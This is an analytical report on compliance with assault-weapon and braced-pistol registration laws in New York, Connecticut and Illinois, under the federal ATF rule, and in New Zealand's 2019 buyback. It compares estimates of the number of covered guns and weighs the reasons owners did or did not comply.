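New York kept its registration totals secret for more than a year after the deadline. Bill Robinson, a radio host in Rochester, requested them under the state's freedom-of-information law. Officials ignored the request and then refused it, so Robinson sued. *Massive noncompliance with SAFE Act* (Smith, 2019) reports that a court decided the SAFE Act protected the registration forms but not the totals. In June 2015 the State Police disclosed that 23,847 people had registered 44,485 weapons.

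Most reports compared this with a stock of one million and concluded that about 4 percent of the guns were registered. The origin of the one-million estimate is hard to trace. The Trace and Smith both attributed it to the gun industry's trade body, NSSF. The gun-rights group NY2A attributed it to Governor Andrew Cuomo, who had championed the law, according to the Associated Press. The New York Daily News attributed an estimate of nearly a million to "law enforcement experts", in a passage that the National Rifle Association's lobbying arm reprinted (NRA-ILA's *Low registration stats suggest low compliance with Gov. Cuomo's landmark SAFE Act* (2015)). The Associated Press (2014) had used the one-million figure ten days before the deadline, when there were not yet any registrations to compare it with.

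None of these reports explains how anyone arrived at the figure of one million. NSSF and Cuomo may have reached it independently, or one may have repeated the other's number. A high figure suited both, because it made the law look more necessary beforehand and more of a failure afterward. The reports also differ on whether the figure counts owners or guns. The Trace wrote that as many as a million New Yorkers owned such weapons, whereas Smith wrote of a million guns. If there were a million owners, only 2.4 percent had registered anything.

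A gun advocate quoted in the Utica Observer-Dispatch gave a higher estimate of 2 to 4 million assault weapons among about 6 million gun owners in New York State, according to NRA-ILA's *SAFE Act under assault* (2015). That would put the registration rate between 1 and 2 percent. But 6 million owners would be roughly two in every five adults in the state, which seems too many when over 40 percent of its people live in New York City.

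National ownership offers a rough check on the figure of a million guns. The 23 million "military-style" rifles in Berrigan and colleagues' national survey work out to about 70 per thousand Americans. A million guns in New York would be about 51 per thousand residents, or nearly three-quarters of the national rate. This is possible, since the SAFE Act also covered some pistols and shotguns, but the state had restricted many of these guns for years and its residents own fewer guns in general. If the true number was half a million, the compliance rate was 9 percent.

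For the registration rate to have reached 50 percent, the state would have had to contain only 89,000 covered guns, or 4.5 per thousand people, about a fifteenth of the national rate for military-style rifles alone. New Yorkers therefore almost certainly registered a small share of the covered guns they owned when the law passed. The 4 percent figure is a guess at that share.

Supporters of the law disputed the conclusion more than the numbers. Leah Gunn Barrett, who ran New Yorkers Against Gun Violence (2015), conceded that nobody knew how many assault weapons there were. She told NPR (2015) that 45,000 was a lot and showed how overdue the law had been. She may be right, but that is an argument for the ban and is irrelevant to whether owners complied.

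### Connecticut's 50,242 applications

Connecticut's police had received 47,916 applications by the end of 2013, plus about 2,100 incomplete ones, according to Haar's (2014) Hartford Courant column, *Tens Of Thousands Flout Gun Registration Law, Risk Becoming Felons*. By April 2014 the total was 50,242, according to the Connecticut Governor's Office's *One Year Later, Historic Gun Violence Prevention Bill Is Making Connecticut Safer*. As in California, some of these applications may never have become registrations.

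Haar's column also introduced many readers to the claim that as few as 15 percent of the guns were registered. The claim relied on estimates from NSSF, which is based in Newtown, and the method behind them can be examined. In 2011 NSSF had used national sales and manufacturing figures to estimate that Connecticut had 1.2 million rifles, of which 372,000 used high-capacity magazines. Jake McGuigan, an NSSF official, told Haar that the new law covered nearly all of those 372,000 rifles.

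McGuigan also offered a more cautious estimate. Between late 1998 and October 2013, Connecticut residents went through 460,000 background checks to buy rifles from shops. About a quarter of the rifles sold in that period were AR-15s, which suggests that the state had 115,000 of them and a compliance rate of 44 percent.

The weak point of the calculation is its assumption that AR-15s made up a quarter of rifle sales. Elsewhere in the column, Haar wrote that they made up 50 to 60 percent of American rifle sales. Both shares could be correct if a quarter is the average over 15 years and the higher share describes recent sales. But rifle checks in Connecticut had soared in the last three of those years, when the AR-15 was most popular, so an average over the whole period would give too little weight to the years when people bought the most. The calculation also leaves out private sales, rifles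 bought before 1998, and every covered gun that was not an AR-15. But some of the guns had left the state by the deadline.

| Assumed stock | Basis | Rate, for 50,242 applications |
|---|---|---|
| 115,000 | A quarter of rifle background checks | 44% |
| 230,000 | Half of the same checks | 22% |
| 276,000 | Sixty percent of the same checks | 18% |
| 372,000 | NSSF's 2011 estimate | 14% |
| 400,000 | Haar's example of 350,000 unregistered rifles, plus those registered | 13% |

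The rate was probably below 44 percent, because the lowest estimate omits so much. How far below depends mostly on whether one trusts a national production figure scaled down to a small state. NSSF's 2011 number relies on that scaling, so it seems the less reliable of its two estimates. McGuigan said the trade body took no position on the compliance rate because it did not believe the law could work anyway.

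Guns.com, a news site for gun owners, gave a much lower figure of about 5 percent in *Connecticut lawmakers seek amnesty* (2014). It divided registrations by the roughly one million background checks for purchases of all guns, including handguns. Most of those guns did not have to be registered under the new law, so the figure does not measure compliance.

#### The late applications

Connecticut received thousands of applications a day as the deadline approached, according to the Wilton Villager's *Gun registration deadline passes in state*. Post offices closed at noon on New Year's Eve. Some forms that owners dropped off that afternoon were postmarked January 2, and the police returned them. John McKinney, the Republican leader in the state senate, asked for an amnesty, but Michael Lawlor, Governor Dannel Malloy's criminal-justice adviser, replied that it was too late.

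By the end of January, Malloy was more accommodating, saying that the police were saving the late applications in case the legislature changed the law, according to the Associated Press (2014). Two weeks later, his lawyers decided that the police could accept some of them without a new law. The state accepted 160 weapon applications signed and notarized by January 1 and postmarked by January 4, according to the Connecticut Governor's Office's *State Will Accept Assault Weapon and Large Capacity Magazine Applications* (2014). It also accepted 398 late declarations of high-capacity magazines, which owners had to report separately.

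The police wrote to the other late applicants, 106 rifle owners and 108 magazine owners, as Guns.com reported in *CT* (2014). The letter told them to disable the item, sell it to a dealer or get it out of the state. The Daily Voice had reported 226 late weapon applications and 506 late magazine declarations. Subtracting the accepted ones leaves 108 magazine declarations, which matches Guns.com's figure, but only 66 weapon applications, so one of the weapon counts is probably wrong.

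Either way, late applications were only about half a percent of the total and hardly affect the compliance rate. But the letters to late applicants may have affected how owners saw the register. These applicants had tried to comply and were in trouble because they had told the police what they owned, while owners who had sent in nothing got no such letter.

A general amnesty might have led owners to register many more guns, but Connecticut did not try one. Haar had urged the legislature to reopen registration and advertise it, though he acknowledged that Malloy would not want that fight in an election year. In 2015, the statute still set the deadline at January 1, 2014.

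### Registrations per resident

Connecticut had 14 registrations per thousand residents and New York had 2.3, based on populations of about 3.6 million and 19.7 million.

If anything, this understates the difference, because it leaves out 10,383 certificates that Connecticut had on file from an earlier registration in 1994. Holders of those certificates did not have to apply again, whereas New Yorkers with older grandfathered guns had to register them in 2013 or 2014. Adding the old certificates raises Connecticut's figure to about 17 per thousand.

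New York City accounts for some of the gap, because few people there own rifles. But even if none of its 8.4 million residents had a covered gun, the rest of the state would have registered only 3.9 guns per thousand residents, less than a third of Connecticut's rate.

Connecticut may also have had more of these guns per resident, but the number would have to be six times New York's to explain the whole difference. NSSF's higher estimate for Connecticut works out to 103 per thousand residents, about twice the 51 per thousand implied by the figure of one million guns for New York. That would make Connecticut's compliance rate three times New York's. NSSF's lower estimate for Connecticut is only 32 per thousand, which would make the rate ten times New York's. The size of the gap is uncertain, but Connecticut's compliance rate is well above New York's on every available estimate.

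### Why New Yorkers registered less

#### Altered rifles

Owners in New York could avoid registration by making simple alterations to their rifles, an option mostly unavailable to owners in Connecticut. This would lower New York's registrations without anyone breaking the law. If New Yorkers had registered at Connecticut's rate, they would have registered about 275,000 guns, or 230,000 more than they did. Alterations could easily explain part of that gap, but explaining all of it would require a very large number of altered rifles.

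The owners and dealers who talked to reporters, however, described deliberate noncompliance. Joseph Fuller, of Cohoes, told NPR that he owned at least one gun that he had to register and hadn't done so. His friends "out in the boondocks" had told him not to bother. Brian Olesen, who owned several outdoor stores near Albany, thought the law was so repressive that people ignored it. Paloma Capanna, the lawyer who won the release of the figures, called the result "a massive act of civil disobedience". But reporters were looking for defiance, so they had less reason to quote an owner who had quietly changed a rifle's stock.

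#### Sheriffs and penalties

Fifty-two of New York's 62 counties passed resolutions against the SAFE Act. Paul VanBlarcum, the sheriff of Ulster County, told Smith that his office was not actively enforcing any part of it. Christopher Moss, the sheriff of Chemung County, told NPR that the law was his lowest priority. Smith reported just 11 arrests statewide for failing to register an otherwise legal assault weapon.

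Connecticut did not look for violators either, Lawlor told Connecticut Public Radio (Cohen, in *New Gun Law Poses New Questions About Those Who Break It*). He added that an otherwise law-abiding owner probably would not get a felony conviction for a first offense. He also said the state's goal was to have fewer of these weapons in circulation, and had never been a complete register. The state expected the number to fall over time because nobody could buy them there anymore. A sales ban can have that effect without a register, though the state would have trouble measuring its progress.

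Lawlor made these remarks after the deadline, however. While Connecticut's owners were deciding whether to register, they risked a felony charge and had no official assurance that the state would leave them alone. Joel Cramer, a gun dealer, thought the law was pointless but registered anyway because he was afraid of losing the right to vote and to own any guns. He also wanted to keep shooting, and an unregistered rifle would have been "a $600 toy sitting in the closet doing nothing." The threat seems able to work even without searches, because owners who take their rifles to a range have to show them to other people.

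In New York the same trip carried less risk, since the penalty was lighter and the local sheriff might well disapprove of the law. This is hard to confirm with county figures. Owners in Ulster County registered 463 guns, or about 2.6 per thousand residents, slightly more than the state average despite Sheriff VanBlarcum's opposition. But VanBlarcum thought 463 was very low, because the county is rural and has, in his words, "a lot of gun enthusiasts". Testing whether a sheriff's attitude made a difference would require estimating how many covered guns each county had.

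#### Fear of confiscation

Shortly before New York's deadline, Stephen Aldstadt, president of the gun-rights group SCOPE, told the Associated Press that people were "pretty much convinced" they would next have to turn in the guns they registered. For some owners, this fear was realistic. The State Police checked whether each applicant could lawfully own a gun, and officers might have to secure the weapons of anyone who failed (New York State Police's *NY State Police Guide to the Safe Act*). Barrett suggested, though she had no figures, that many of the owners who did not register could not have passed. Anyone who could not pass would have been reporting themselves by registering.

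Connecticut owners had a similar worry, so fear explains the low registration in both states better than it explains the gap between them. Tony Guglielmo, a Republican state senator who voted against the law, had expected the vast majority of owners to register. After the deadline, a constituent who compared the situation to Prohibition told him that most of the constituent's friends with AR-15s had not registered them.

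#### Earlier registration and sales records

Some Connecticut owners had reason to be less afraid, because people who registered guns in 1994 had kept them and the 2013 law recognized their certificates. New York's earlier ban had not created a comparable register. But Connecticut issued only a fifth as many certificates in the 1994 round as it received applications in 2013, so most of the 2013 applicants had probably not taken part in the earlier round.

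Connecticut's sales records may have had more influence. Haar noted that officials could compare the people who had passed background checks to buy such rifles with those who had registered, and Lawlor said that the state "could send them a letter." Cohen reported that officials had no way to identify the violators. These accounts are compatible, because a sales record can identify a buyer but can't show whether the buyer still has the rifle. Owners who remembered filling in a state form at the shop might have registered just in case, and Connecticut's application would have reminded them, because it asked for a copy of that form.

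#### Publicity

New York had a website and telephone hotline within a week of the law's passage, with photographs to help owners identify covered guns (DeFrancisco 2013, *Governor Cuomo Sets Up Website and Hotline*). Owners could get forms at police barracks and from at least one county clerk. Opponents also publicized the deadline by protesting against it at the Capitol. In Connecticut, gun groups complained that many owners had never heard of the requirement (CT Mirror 2014). Not knowing about the requirement may well have reduced registration in Connecticut, but it doesn't explain well why New York did worse.

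Connecticut's harsher penalty and its list of named models look like the most important differences, since both made the law harder for owners to ignore. A comparison of only two states can't separate the effects of the penalty and the list, or rule out that the shooting itself affected people who lived near it more strongly.

### Connecticut again, and Illinois

Connecticut widened its ban in June 2023. The new law covered guns that did not legally count as rifles, pistols or shotguns, including some with the kind of arm brace that federal regulators were also targeting that year. It also covered certain guns made before September 1994. Owners had until May 1, 2024, to apply for a certificate, according to Giffords. The state still asked for a thumbprint and either proof of purchase or a sworn statement, according to the Connecticut Department of Emergency Services and Public Protection's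 *Assault Weapon Certificate Application* (2023). Determining whether people had become more or less willing to register since 2013 would require a count of the new certificates and an estimate of the number of newly covered guns.

Illinois banned sales of assault weapons in January 2023 and gave existing owners until January 1, 2024, to declare theirs to the Illinois State Police. By then about 29,000 people had declared some 69,000 guns. News reports often put compliance at 1.2 percent, dividing those 29,000 people by the 2.4 million residents with a state firearm owner's card.

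The number of cardholders is far too large a denominator, because Illinois also requires the card for owning an ordinary shotgun or handgun. If one cardholder in ten had a covered gun, 12 percent of those owners complied. At the national survey's rate of 70 military-style rifles per thousand people, Illinois would have about 880,000 of them, and the compliance rate would be 8 percent. Illinois received about 5.5 declarations per thousand residents, more than twice New York's rate and well under half of Connecticut's.

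## Registration of braced pistols in the United States, 2023

In January 2023 the ATF created a national registration requirement by reinterpreting a 1934 law, whereas New York, Connecticut and Illinois had created theirs by passing new laws. Owners of perhaps three million braced pistols, most of which the ATF had treated as ordinary handguns for a decade, had four months to register or alter them. The ATF received about 255,000 applications, and a federal court threw out the rule within 18 months.

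### The brace and the rule

A stabilizing brace attaches to the back of a large pistol and steadies it against the shooter's forearm. The inventor of the first brace designed it so that a veteran who had lost a limb could fire an AR-15-type pistol with one hand, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Handguns, Stabilizing Braces, and Related Components* (2021). A brace also sticks out behind the gun roughly where a rifle's stock would be, so a shooter can press it against the shoulder instead.

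Under the National Firearms Act of 1934, a rifle with a barrel shorter than 16 inches is a "short-barreled rifle". Its owner has to register it with the ATF, and in 2023 anyone making one normally also had to pay a $200 tax. A pistol with an equally short barrel needs no federal registration. The legal difference is that a rifle's maker designed it to be fired from the shoulder.

In November 2012 the ATF decided that adding a brace did not turn a pistol into a rifle, but it then wavered for years. In a 2015 open letter it questioned whether owners could use braces as shoulder stocks, and it later seemed to retreat from that in private letters. In 2018 the ATF charged someone over a pistol with a similar attachment, but a jury acquitted the defendant, partly because the ATF had measured the gun wrongly. In December 2020 it published draft guidance and withdrew it five days later.

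The final rule took effect on January 31, 2023. It classified a braced pistol as a rifle if the brace gave the shooter a surface to put against the shoulder and other factors suggested that the gun was meant to be fired from there. The six factors included the gun's weight, its sights, the maker's advertising and how people generally used such guns. The ATF expected the rule to cover about 99 percent of braced pistols.

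Owners had until May 31 to register without paying the tax. ATF's *Removing Factoring Criteria for Firearms with Attached "Stabilizing Braces"* (2026) lists their other options. They could fit a barrel of at least 16 inches, hand the gun to the ATF or destroy it. They could also remove the brace, but then had to dispose of it or alter it so that it could not be reattached.

### 255,162 applications

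The ATF had received 255,162 applications by June 1, 2023. The number comes from a statement that Erik Longnecker, deputy chief of the agency's public affairs division, gave to the news site The Reload, not from published statistics. Bearing Arms' *Massive non-compliance with ATF's pistol brace rule* (2023) reprinted the statement. Individual owners had to file a separate application for each gun, so the number mostly counts guns rather than people.

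ATF's analysis of the rule's costs, *Factoring Criteria for Firearms with Attached "Stabilizing Braces"* (2023), estimated the number of guns with braces from manufacturers' reports that they had sold between 3 million and 7 million braces from 2013 to 2020. It used the lowest figure because ATF's experts thought the companies had exaggerated. It then subtracted 1 percent for guns that the rule would not cover, which left 2.97 million guns belonging to about 1.4 million individual owners and some 17,000 businesses. Using the low figure also lowered the estimated cost of the rule, which was about $267 million a year with 3 million braces and $582 million with 7 million.

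The Congressional Research Service gave a much higher range of 10 to 40 million. It called these "unofficial estimates" and named no source for them. The range covered "stabilizing braces and similar components", including those not attached to a gun. Later citations have tended to drop these qualifications. In a complaint to the bureau, *Cassidy Letter to ATF on Braced Pistols*, Senator Cassidy (2026) cited the range as the Service's own estimate of pistol braces and added that the current number was probably far higher.

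The ATF rejected the range by comparing it with pistol production. American companies made about 32.4 million pistols between 2013 and 2020, so 40 million braces would be more than one for every new pistol, including small ones that nobody would put a brace on. The comparison seems decisive against 40 million but less convincing against 10 million, because it leaves out imported pistols, pistols made before 2013 and guns that people assembled at home from separately sold receivers.

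| Assumed stock | Source | Rate, for 255,162 applications |
|---|---|---|
| 2.97 million | ATF's main estimate | 8.6% |
| 3.7 million | The same, plus two more years of average sales | 6.9% |
| 7 million | Brace makers' highest figure | 3.6% |
| 10 million | Congressional Research Service, low end | 2.6% |
| 40 million | Congressional Research Service, high end | 0.6% |

The second row is there because the ATF's estimate covers sales only up to 2020, and people went on buying braces after that.

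Some owners could not realistically register because their states generally prohibited short-barreled rifles. The ATF counted eleven such states, with 31 percent of the country's population. If braced pistols were spread evenly across the population, about 2.05 million of the 2.97 million the ATF estimated were in the other states, and owners there applied to register 12 percent of them. Braced pistols were presumably rarer where state law was stricter, so the ATF's estimate implies a rate between 9 and 12 percent for owners who could register.

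### Braces that owners removed

Registration was only one way to comply, and an owner who removed a brace did not have to tell anyone. The ATF had used crude methods to forecast how many guns would end up in each category.

| Response | Guns, in the ATF's forecast | How the ATF got the number |
|---|---|---|
| Register | 1,774,356 | Assumed 60% of individual owners, plus most dealers and half of manufacturers |
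| Hand in to the ATF | 373,189 | Mainly half the population share of states that restrict both short-barreled rifles and assault weapons |
| Destroy | 373,189 | The same as for handing in |
| Fit a longer barrel | 208,898 | Population share of states that restrict only short-barreled rifles, plus businesses able to do the work |
| Remove the brace | 240,368 | Whatever remained |

Applications came to 14 percent of the registrations the ATF had forecast. Its forecast for brace removal is little use as a check, because the ATF guessed the other outcomes and assigned the remainder to removal.

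The ATF's estimate of brace removals also looks too low. The agency expected owners to register about seven guns for every one that lost its brace, although removing a brace cost little more than the price of the brace. Registering a gun took an estimated 2.33 hours of paperwork, required fingerprints and a passport photo, and put the owner's name in a federal register. Many owners who wanted to stay within the law would surely have removed the brace instead.

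If the ATF was right about the number of braced pistols and the number that owners would hand in, destroy or fit with longer barrels, full compliance would have required owners to remove braces from about 1.76 million guns, more than seven times the agency's forecast. Around 70 percent of the guns were within the law by the deadline if owners removed half that many braces, and 49 percent were if removals matched the forecast. Both percentages are generous, because they accept the ATF's low estimate of the number of guns and its guess that owners would give up or destroy about 750,000 of them.

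The ATF's recent ban on bump stocks, devices that let a semi-automatic rifle fire much faster, had already given some reason to doubt that guess. People turned in 580 of an estimated 520,000. That count doesn't measure compliance either, because owners could also comply by destroying their bump stocks at home. When owners can comply in private, a government may learn little from the number of items it receives.

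Registration under the brace rule was therefore very low, but compliance could have been anywhere from low to fairly high. Inspecting guns now would not show how many owners complied, because an owner who threw away a brace in May 2023 could have bought another once the courts suspended the rule.

### The lawsuits

Opponents sued within weeks. The plaintiffs in one of the Texas cases were gun owner William Mock, the manufacturer Maxim Defense and the Firearms Policy Coalition, the gun-rights group that had tracked California's registrations. On March 30 a district judge refused to block the rule while the case went on. That gave owners following the news in April some reason to think the rule would survive.

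On May 23, eight days before the May 31 deadline, a federal appeals court ordered the ATF not to enforce the rule against the plaintiffs. District courts in Texas issued similar orders on May 31. By mid-June the orders covered two manufacturers and their customers, four national advocacy groups and their members, one state's agencies and employees, and eight individuals.

Two people with the same pistol could therefore be in different legal positions because one of them belonged to a gun group. This gave owners a reason to join one, and Gutowski's *Newsletter* at The Reload credited the rule in its headline with driving sign-ups. The difference in legal position also complicates the compliance rate, since an owner whom the ATF could not prosecute arguably had no duty to register. If protected owners held a third of the 2.97 million guns in the ATF's figure, excluding those guns would raise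 the registration rate from 9 percent to as much as 13 percent.

Courts kept ruling for the plaintiffs. The appeals court held on August 1, 2023 that they were likely to succeed, and on November 8 another Texas judge suspended the rule nationwide. On June 13, 2024, the judge who had refused to block the rule in March 2023 struck it down, calling its six factors "impermissibly vague". In August 2024, a second appeals court also found the rule probably unlawful, partly because the ATF had not explained how much surface area made a brace a shoulder stock.

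The ATF now accepts much of this criticism. In its 2026 proposal to repeal the rule, the agency concedes that owners were unsure how to apply such technical criteria to their own guns, and that some might not have known the rule covered them. The agency had a reason to stress this confusion, since it was arguing for repeal. *Removing Factoring Criteria for Firearms with Attached Stabilizing Braces* (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026) opposes repeal and argues that the rule replaced inconsistent decisions about individual guns with predictable criteria.

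### Why legal doubt rewards waiting

Owners lost almost nothing by waiting until the last day to apply. The ATF accepted online applications until 11:59 p.m. on May 31, and a court might block the rule before then. Someone who applied in February gave the ATF their fingerprints, photograph and serial number but got no more protection than someone who applied in the final hour. Owners who waited until May 23 learned that an appeals court had doubts about the rule, and those in the protected groups no longer had to worry about the deadline.

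Doubt about whether the rule would survive lowered the expected cost of missing the deadline. Suppose an owner would pay $300 to avoid the paperwork and stay off a federal list. They think a prosecution would cost them the equivalent of $300,000, and they put the chance of one at 1 in 500 if the rule survives. If the rule is certain to survive, not registering has an expected cost of $600, so they should register. If they think it has only a 40 percent chance of surviving, the expected cost falls to $240 and they should not register, even though the penalty and the chance of getting caught under the rule are the same.

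Owners who missed the deadline also had a fallback. If the rule was upheld, they could no longer register the gun tax-free, but they could still take off the brace. They would have been breaking the law in the meantime, though the ATF would have had trouble finding out. The risk turned out to be close to zero, but owners could not have known that in May 2023. The ATF says it "never actively enforced" the rule and investigated nobody solely for having a braced pistol.

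It is unclear how much of the low count came from this sort of calculation. Longnecker's total isn't broken down by week, so it can't show whether applications fell after the appeals court intervened. Owners also had other reasons not to register, including anger at the bureau for reversing its own advice. And New Yorkers registered a similarly small share of their assault weapons, although no court had suspended that requirement. Legal doubt probably reduced the number of registrations, but the rule might have drawn few even without that doubt.

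Some owners may have applied more for the benefits of registration than to comply with the rule. Registration let them replace the brace with a shoulder stock, and the government was waiving the usual $200 tax. Anyone who already wanted a short-barreled rifle therefore had good reason to apply, even if they expected the rule to be struck down. The ATF later acknowledged that some applicants might have already fitted ordinary stocks in anticipation of approval.

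### What happened to the applications

The court's decision did not cancel the applications. The ATF kept them separate from its ordinary work and did not include them in the 228,096 pending applications it reported in April 2024 (ATF 2024). Many were still pending in October 2025, more than two years after the deadline.

ATF's *Information Regarding Pending NFA Forbearance Applicants* (2025) gave these owners until November 10 of that year to withdraw their applications. ATF would process the application of anyone who did nothing, so an owner who had applied only because of the rule and missed the notice could end up with a registered short-barreled rifle that the rule no longer required them to register. People who had applied on paper had to withdraw by email, giving their name, a description of the gun and its serial number. The notice contains no promise to delete the details of people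 who withdrew, and it does not give the number of applications still pending. ATF's published registry totals do not separately count guns that owners registered because of the rule.

Registering still had some value, because striking down the rule left the 1934 law in place. The ATF has gone back to judging braced guns case by case, and it could still classify one as a short-barreled rifle. In its *GOA Braces Letter to ATF* (2025), Gun Owners of America complained that a branch of the bureau had written privately to a member and seemed to put every braced pistol in that category. The group was suing the ATF over the rule and had an interest in the most alarming reading, but an owner with an approved registration would not have to worry about whether it was right.

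Owners who waited can now register on the same terms and get the same protection. Congress cut the tax on short-barreled rifles to zero from January 1, 2026, and ATF's *Current Processing Times* (2026) lists an average wait of five days for online applications. By early November of that year, people had filed 188,039 applications to make and register short-barreled rifles, without any deadline. The brace rule had brought in 255,162 applications in four months, under threat of prosecution.

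## New Zealand's 2019 buyback and its new firearms registry

In 2019, New Zealand's Parliament banned a broad class of semi-automatic guns and offered to buy them from their owners. The police had a partial list of who owned them, which the ATF lacked when it tried to register braced pistols. The list covered about 15,000 of the banned guns, and by February 2020 the police had accounted for 95 percent of those. For the other banned guns, the compliance rate could be anything from about a quarter to nearly 100 percent. Since 2023, the government has been building a register of every gun that licensed owners have.

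### The ban and the buyback

New Zealand once kept a paper register of guns. According to the Office of the Auditor-General, two-thirds of its entries were wrong in some respect in 1973, and officials then decided that maintaining it cost more than it was worth. The Arms Act of 1983 replaced registration of most guns with licensing of owners. From 1992 anyone who wanted a military-style semi-automatic also needed special permission, later known as an E endorsement, and the police kept a record of these guns.

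On March 15, 2019, a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch. Six days later the government reclassified some semi-automatic guns by executive order. On April 11 Parliament almost unanimously passed a law banning them, along with certain magazines and parts. An amnesty gave owners until December 20 to comply without being prosecuted.

Most of those who complied sold their guns to the government. The accounting firm KPMG drew up a price list based on market values just before the attacks. Owners got 95 percent of the listed price for a gun in new or near-new condition, 70 percent for a used one and 25 percent for one in poor condition. The police kept learning of models they had missed, so the list grew from 314 guns in June to 454 by late October, which confused some owners. People without a license could also hand in guns under an amnesty, which protected them from prosecution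 but didn't pay them. Guns surrendered under the amnesty made up about 9 percent of those collected.

Owners mostly did not use the buyback to get rid of junk, as can happen in such programs. Assessors judged 58 percent of the guns to be in new or near-new condition and only 2 percent to be in poor condition.

Owners who wanted to keep a gun had two options, one of which was to have an approved gunsmith permanently alter it so that it was no longer banned. The police would pay up to $300 of the bill (all sums in this section are in New Zealand dollars). This option opened only in mid-September, halfway through the scheme, because nobody regulated gunsmiths and the police had to find ones they could trust. Gunsmiths had altered 2,717 guns by the deadline, and another 1,208 applications were still open in February.

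Owners could instead pay $204 to apply for an endorsement to keep a banned gun for a specific purpose, such as pest control or a collection. The police received 1,750 applications, and by mid-February they had approved 611 and refused 117.

The police ran 605 collection events in places like stadiums and community halls, including one event on the remote Chatham Islands. A typical event needed at least 16 police staff and nine contractors. They checked each gun for ammunition, assessed and photographed it, and then crushed it in three places with a machine. Owners could also hand in guns at 43 gun shops, which took in about 11 percent of the total.

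The police drew on 20 profiles of likely participants, which they called "personas", for their publicity. One was a "reactive confirmer", who would do the minimum the law required without being deliberately difficult. Another was a "sentimentalist", who had guns of great financial or sentimental value and might not want to part with them. The police predicted how each type of owner would behave and what that owner would need to know, and adapted their messages to some extent.

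It is hard to tell whether the profiles helped. The police had no formal way to track gun owners' attitudes during the scheme, apart from a survey of 438 people at 19 of the events. Of those surveyed, 93 percent described a positive experience and 78 percent thought the payment was fair. But the survey included only people who attended, so it can't show what the owners who stayed away thought of the prices.

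### Estimating the number of banned guns

By February 13, 2020, owners had handed in or altered 61,332 guns. Police estimates of how many guns the ban covered varied so widely that 61,332 could be almost any share of the total.

| Police estimate | Share assumed to be banned | Stock | Rate, for 61,332 guns |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2019, low | 5% of rifles, 1% of shotguns | 54,910 | 112% |
| April 2019, low | 5% of all guns | 60,000 | 102% |
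| March 2019, high | 20% of rifles, 2% of shotguns | 172,525 | 36% |
| April 2019, high | 20% of all guns | 240,000 | 26% |

The March estimates started from a total of about 1.15 million guns in the country. Of these, 13,175 were the military-style guns on police records, and the police counted all of them as banned. They put the rest at 758,811 rifles and 379,405 shotguns. The rifle figure is almost exactly twice the shotgun figure, so somebody had probably assumed that two-thirds of the remaining guns were rifles.

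The police then had to guess what percentage of these rifles and shotguns the new law covered. They based the higher percentages on their own knowledge and on conversations with retailers they trusted. The different guesses about rifles account for nearly all of the gap between the two March estimates, because each extra percentage point adds about 7,600 guns.

The 240,000 figure is cruder because it applies the 20 percent to every gun in the country. Less than two weeks earlier, the police had assumed that no more than 2 percent of shotguns were affected. Treating shotguns like rifles adds about 68,000 guns. The 36 percent rate therefore has a somewhat better basis than the 26 percent rate at the bottom of the official range.

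The low estimates must be wrong. Owners handed in or altered about 51,000 guns that had not been on police records, but the low March estimate allowed for fewer than 42,000 such guns. To account for 51,000, the law must have covered at least 6 percent of rifles, unless the country had more rifles or banned shotguns than the police thought. This raises the minimum estimate a little but doesn't lower the maximum.

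The New Zealand Institute of Economic Research, the consultancy that reviewed the estimates for the police, had medium confidence in the total number of guns but low confidence in the share that was banned, because the import categories were mismatched and owners could easily convert a legal gun into a banned one or back again.

The older rules already had this weakness. A semi-automatic rifle counted as an ordinary gun until somebody fitted a large magazine, which anyone could buy, and then its owner needed an E endorsement. Under the new law, some shotguns were banned only because they had an extendable magazine, so an owner who handed in the magazine could lawfully keep the gun. This reduced the number of banned guns without adding to the number surrendered. Even a perfect count of New Zealand's rifles and shotguns would not have shown how many were banned on a given day, because that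 depended partly on which magazines their owners had.

### The guns on police records

By the end of 2019, the police had records of 15,037 military-style guns, the only group whose total number is not based on a guess.

| Status on February 20, 2020 | Guns | Share of recorded guns |
|---|---|---|
| Handed in | 10,009 | 67% |
| In progress | 4,211 | 28% |
| Not accounted for | 817 | 5% |

The guns in progress were mostly waiting for the police to decide on an endorsement or process a dealer's claim. Their owners had come forward but still had the guns, which they were not allowed to use. The 95 percent that the police accounted for is therefore a broad compliance rate that includes these guns, while 67 percent had left private hands.

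The same calculation is almost useless for the unrecorded guns, because estimates of how many existed vary so widely. Owners handed in or altered about 51,000 of them, which is 23 percent of the April high estimate, 32 percent of the March high estimate, and over 100 percent of either low estimate.

These figures do not show whether owners of unrecorded guns were less willing to comply. If there were only about 54,000 such guns, their owners complied at the same rate as owners of recorded guns, but if there were 159,000, as the March high estimate implies, they complied at a far lower rate. The police would not be able to tell these two cases apart.

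#### Why owners of recorded guns came forward

The police contacted everybody with an E endorsement, including by telephone, to make sure they had a chance to comply and knew the consequences if they did not. These owners also knew that the police could look up a missing gun and ask where it was. An owner whose rifle was not on any list took much less risk by keeping quiet.

But these owners may have been more law-abiding from the start. They had asked the police for special permission to own their guns, which people inclined to defy gun laws are less likely to do. They already expected closer supervision than other license holders did, and might have complied at a high rate even if nobody had called them.

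They probably also had less doubt about whether the ban applied to them, because every gun that needed an E endorsement was banned. Owners of other semi-automatics might have had to look up the model and magazine, and the Office of the Auditor-General found that detailed technical information was hard to find on the police website. An owner who misread the rules would count as noncompliant in any survey of the remaining guns, even without having decided to break the law.

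Payment can't explain much of the difference, since the police offered it to licensed owners of both kinds of gun, but it may still have been necessary. Records and payment together aren't always enough. In 2026, Canadian owners left at least 30,000 previously registered guns undeclared, though the final deadline for giving them up had not yet passed.

The New Zealand figures cannot separate the effects of the records, the calls and the kind of people who had endorsements. A fair test would compare owners the police contacted with similar owners they did not, but the police contacted everyone on the list. The records did at least make the calls possible by identifying the owners.

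#### Errors in the records

During 2019, the police raised their count of military-style guns from 13,175 to 14,286 and then to 15,037. The number of guns they accounted for was 108 percent of the first count, so their records were missing at least a thousand guns when Parliament passed the ban, even though they had been tracking this category for decades.

The police records also contained errors in the other direction. Some owners told the auditors that the police had the wrong details of what they owned, or had asked for guns they had already handed in. The police kept the old records and the buyback records in separate computer systems, and prioritised contacting owners over reconciling the two.

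Some of the 817 guns counted as missing may therefore never have been missing. Others were waiting for a gunsmith, or were no longer banned because the owner had handed in a part, so the true rate for guns on the list could be higher than 95 percent. The rate for all military-style guns could be lower if owners had some that were never listed.

### What the buyback cost

In early 2020 the police expected compensation to total about $120 million. The government had budgeted $150 million, based on the middle of the police estimates. The underspend is only weak evidence that owners held back some of their guns, because the budget itself depended on guesses about rifles.

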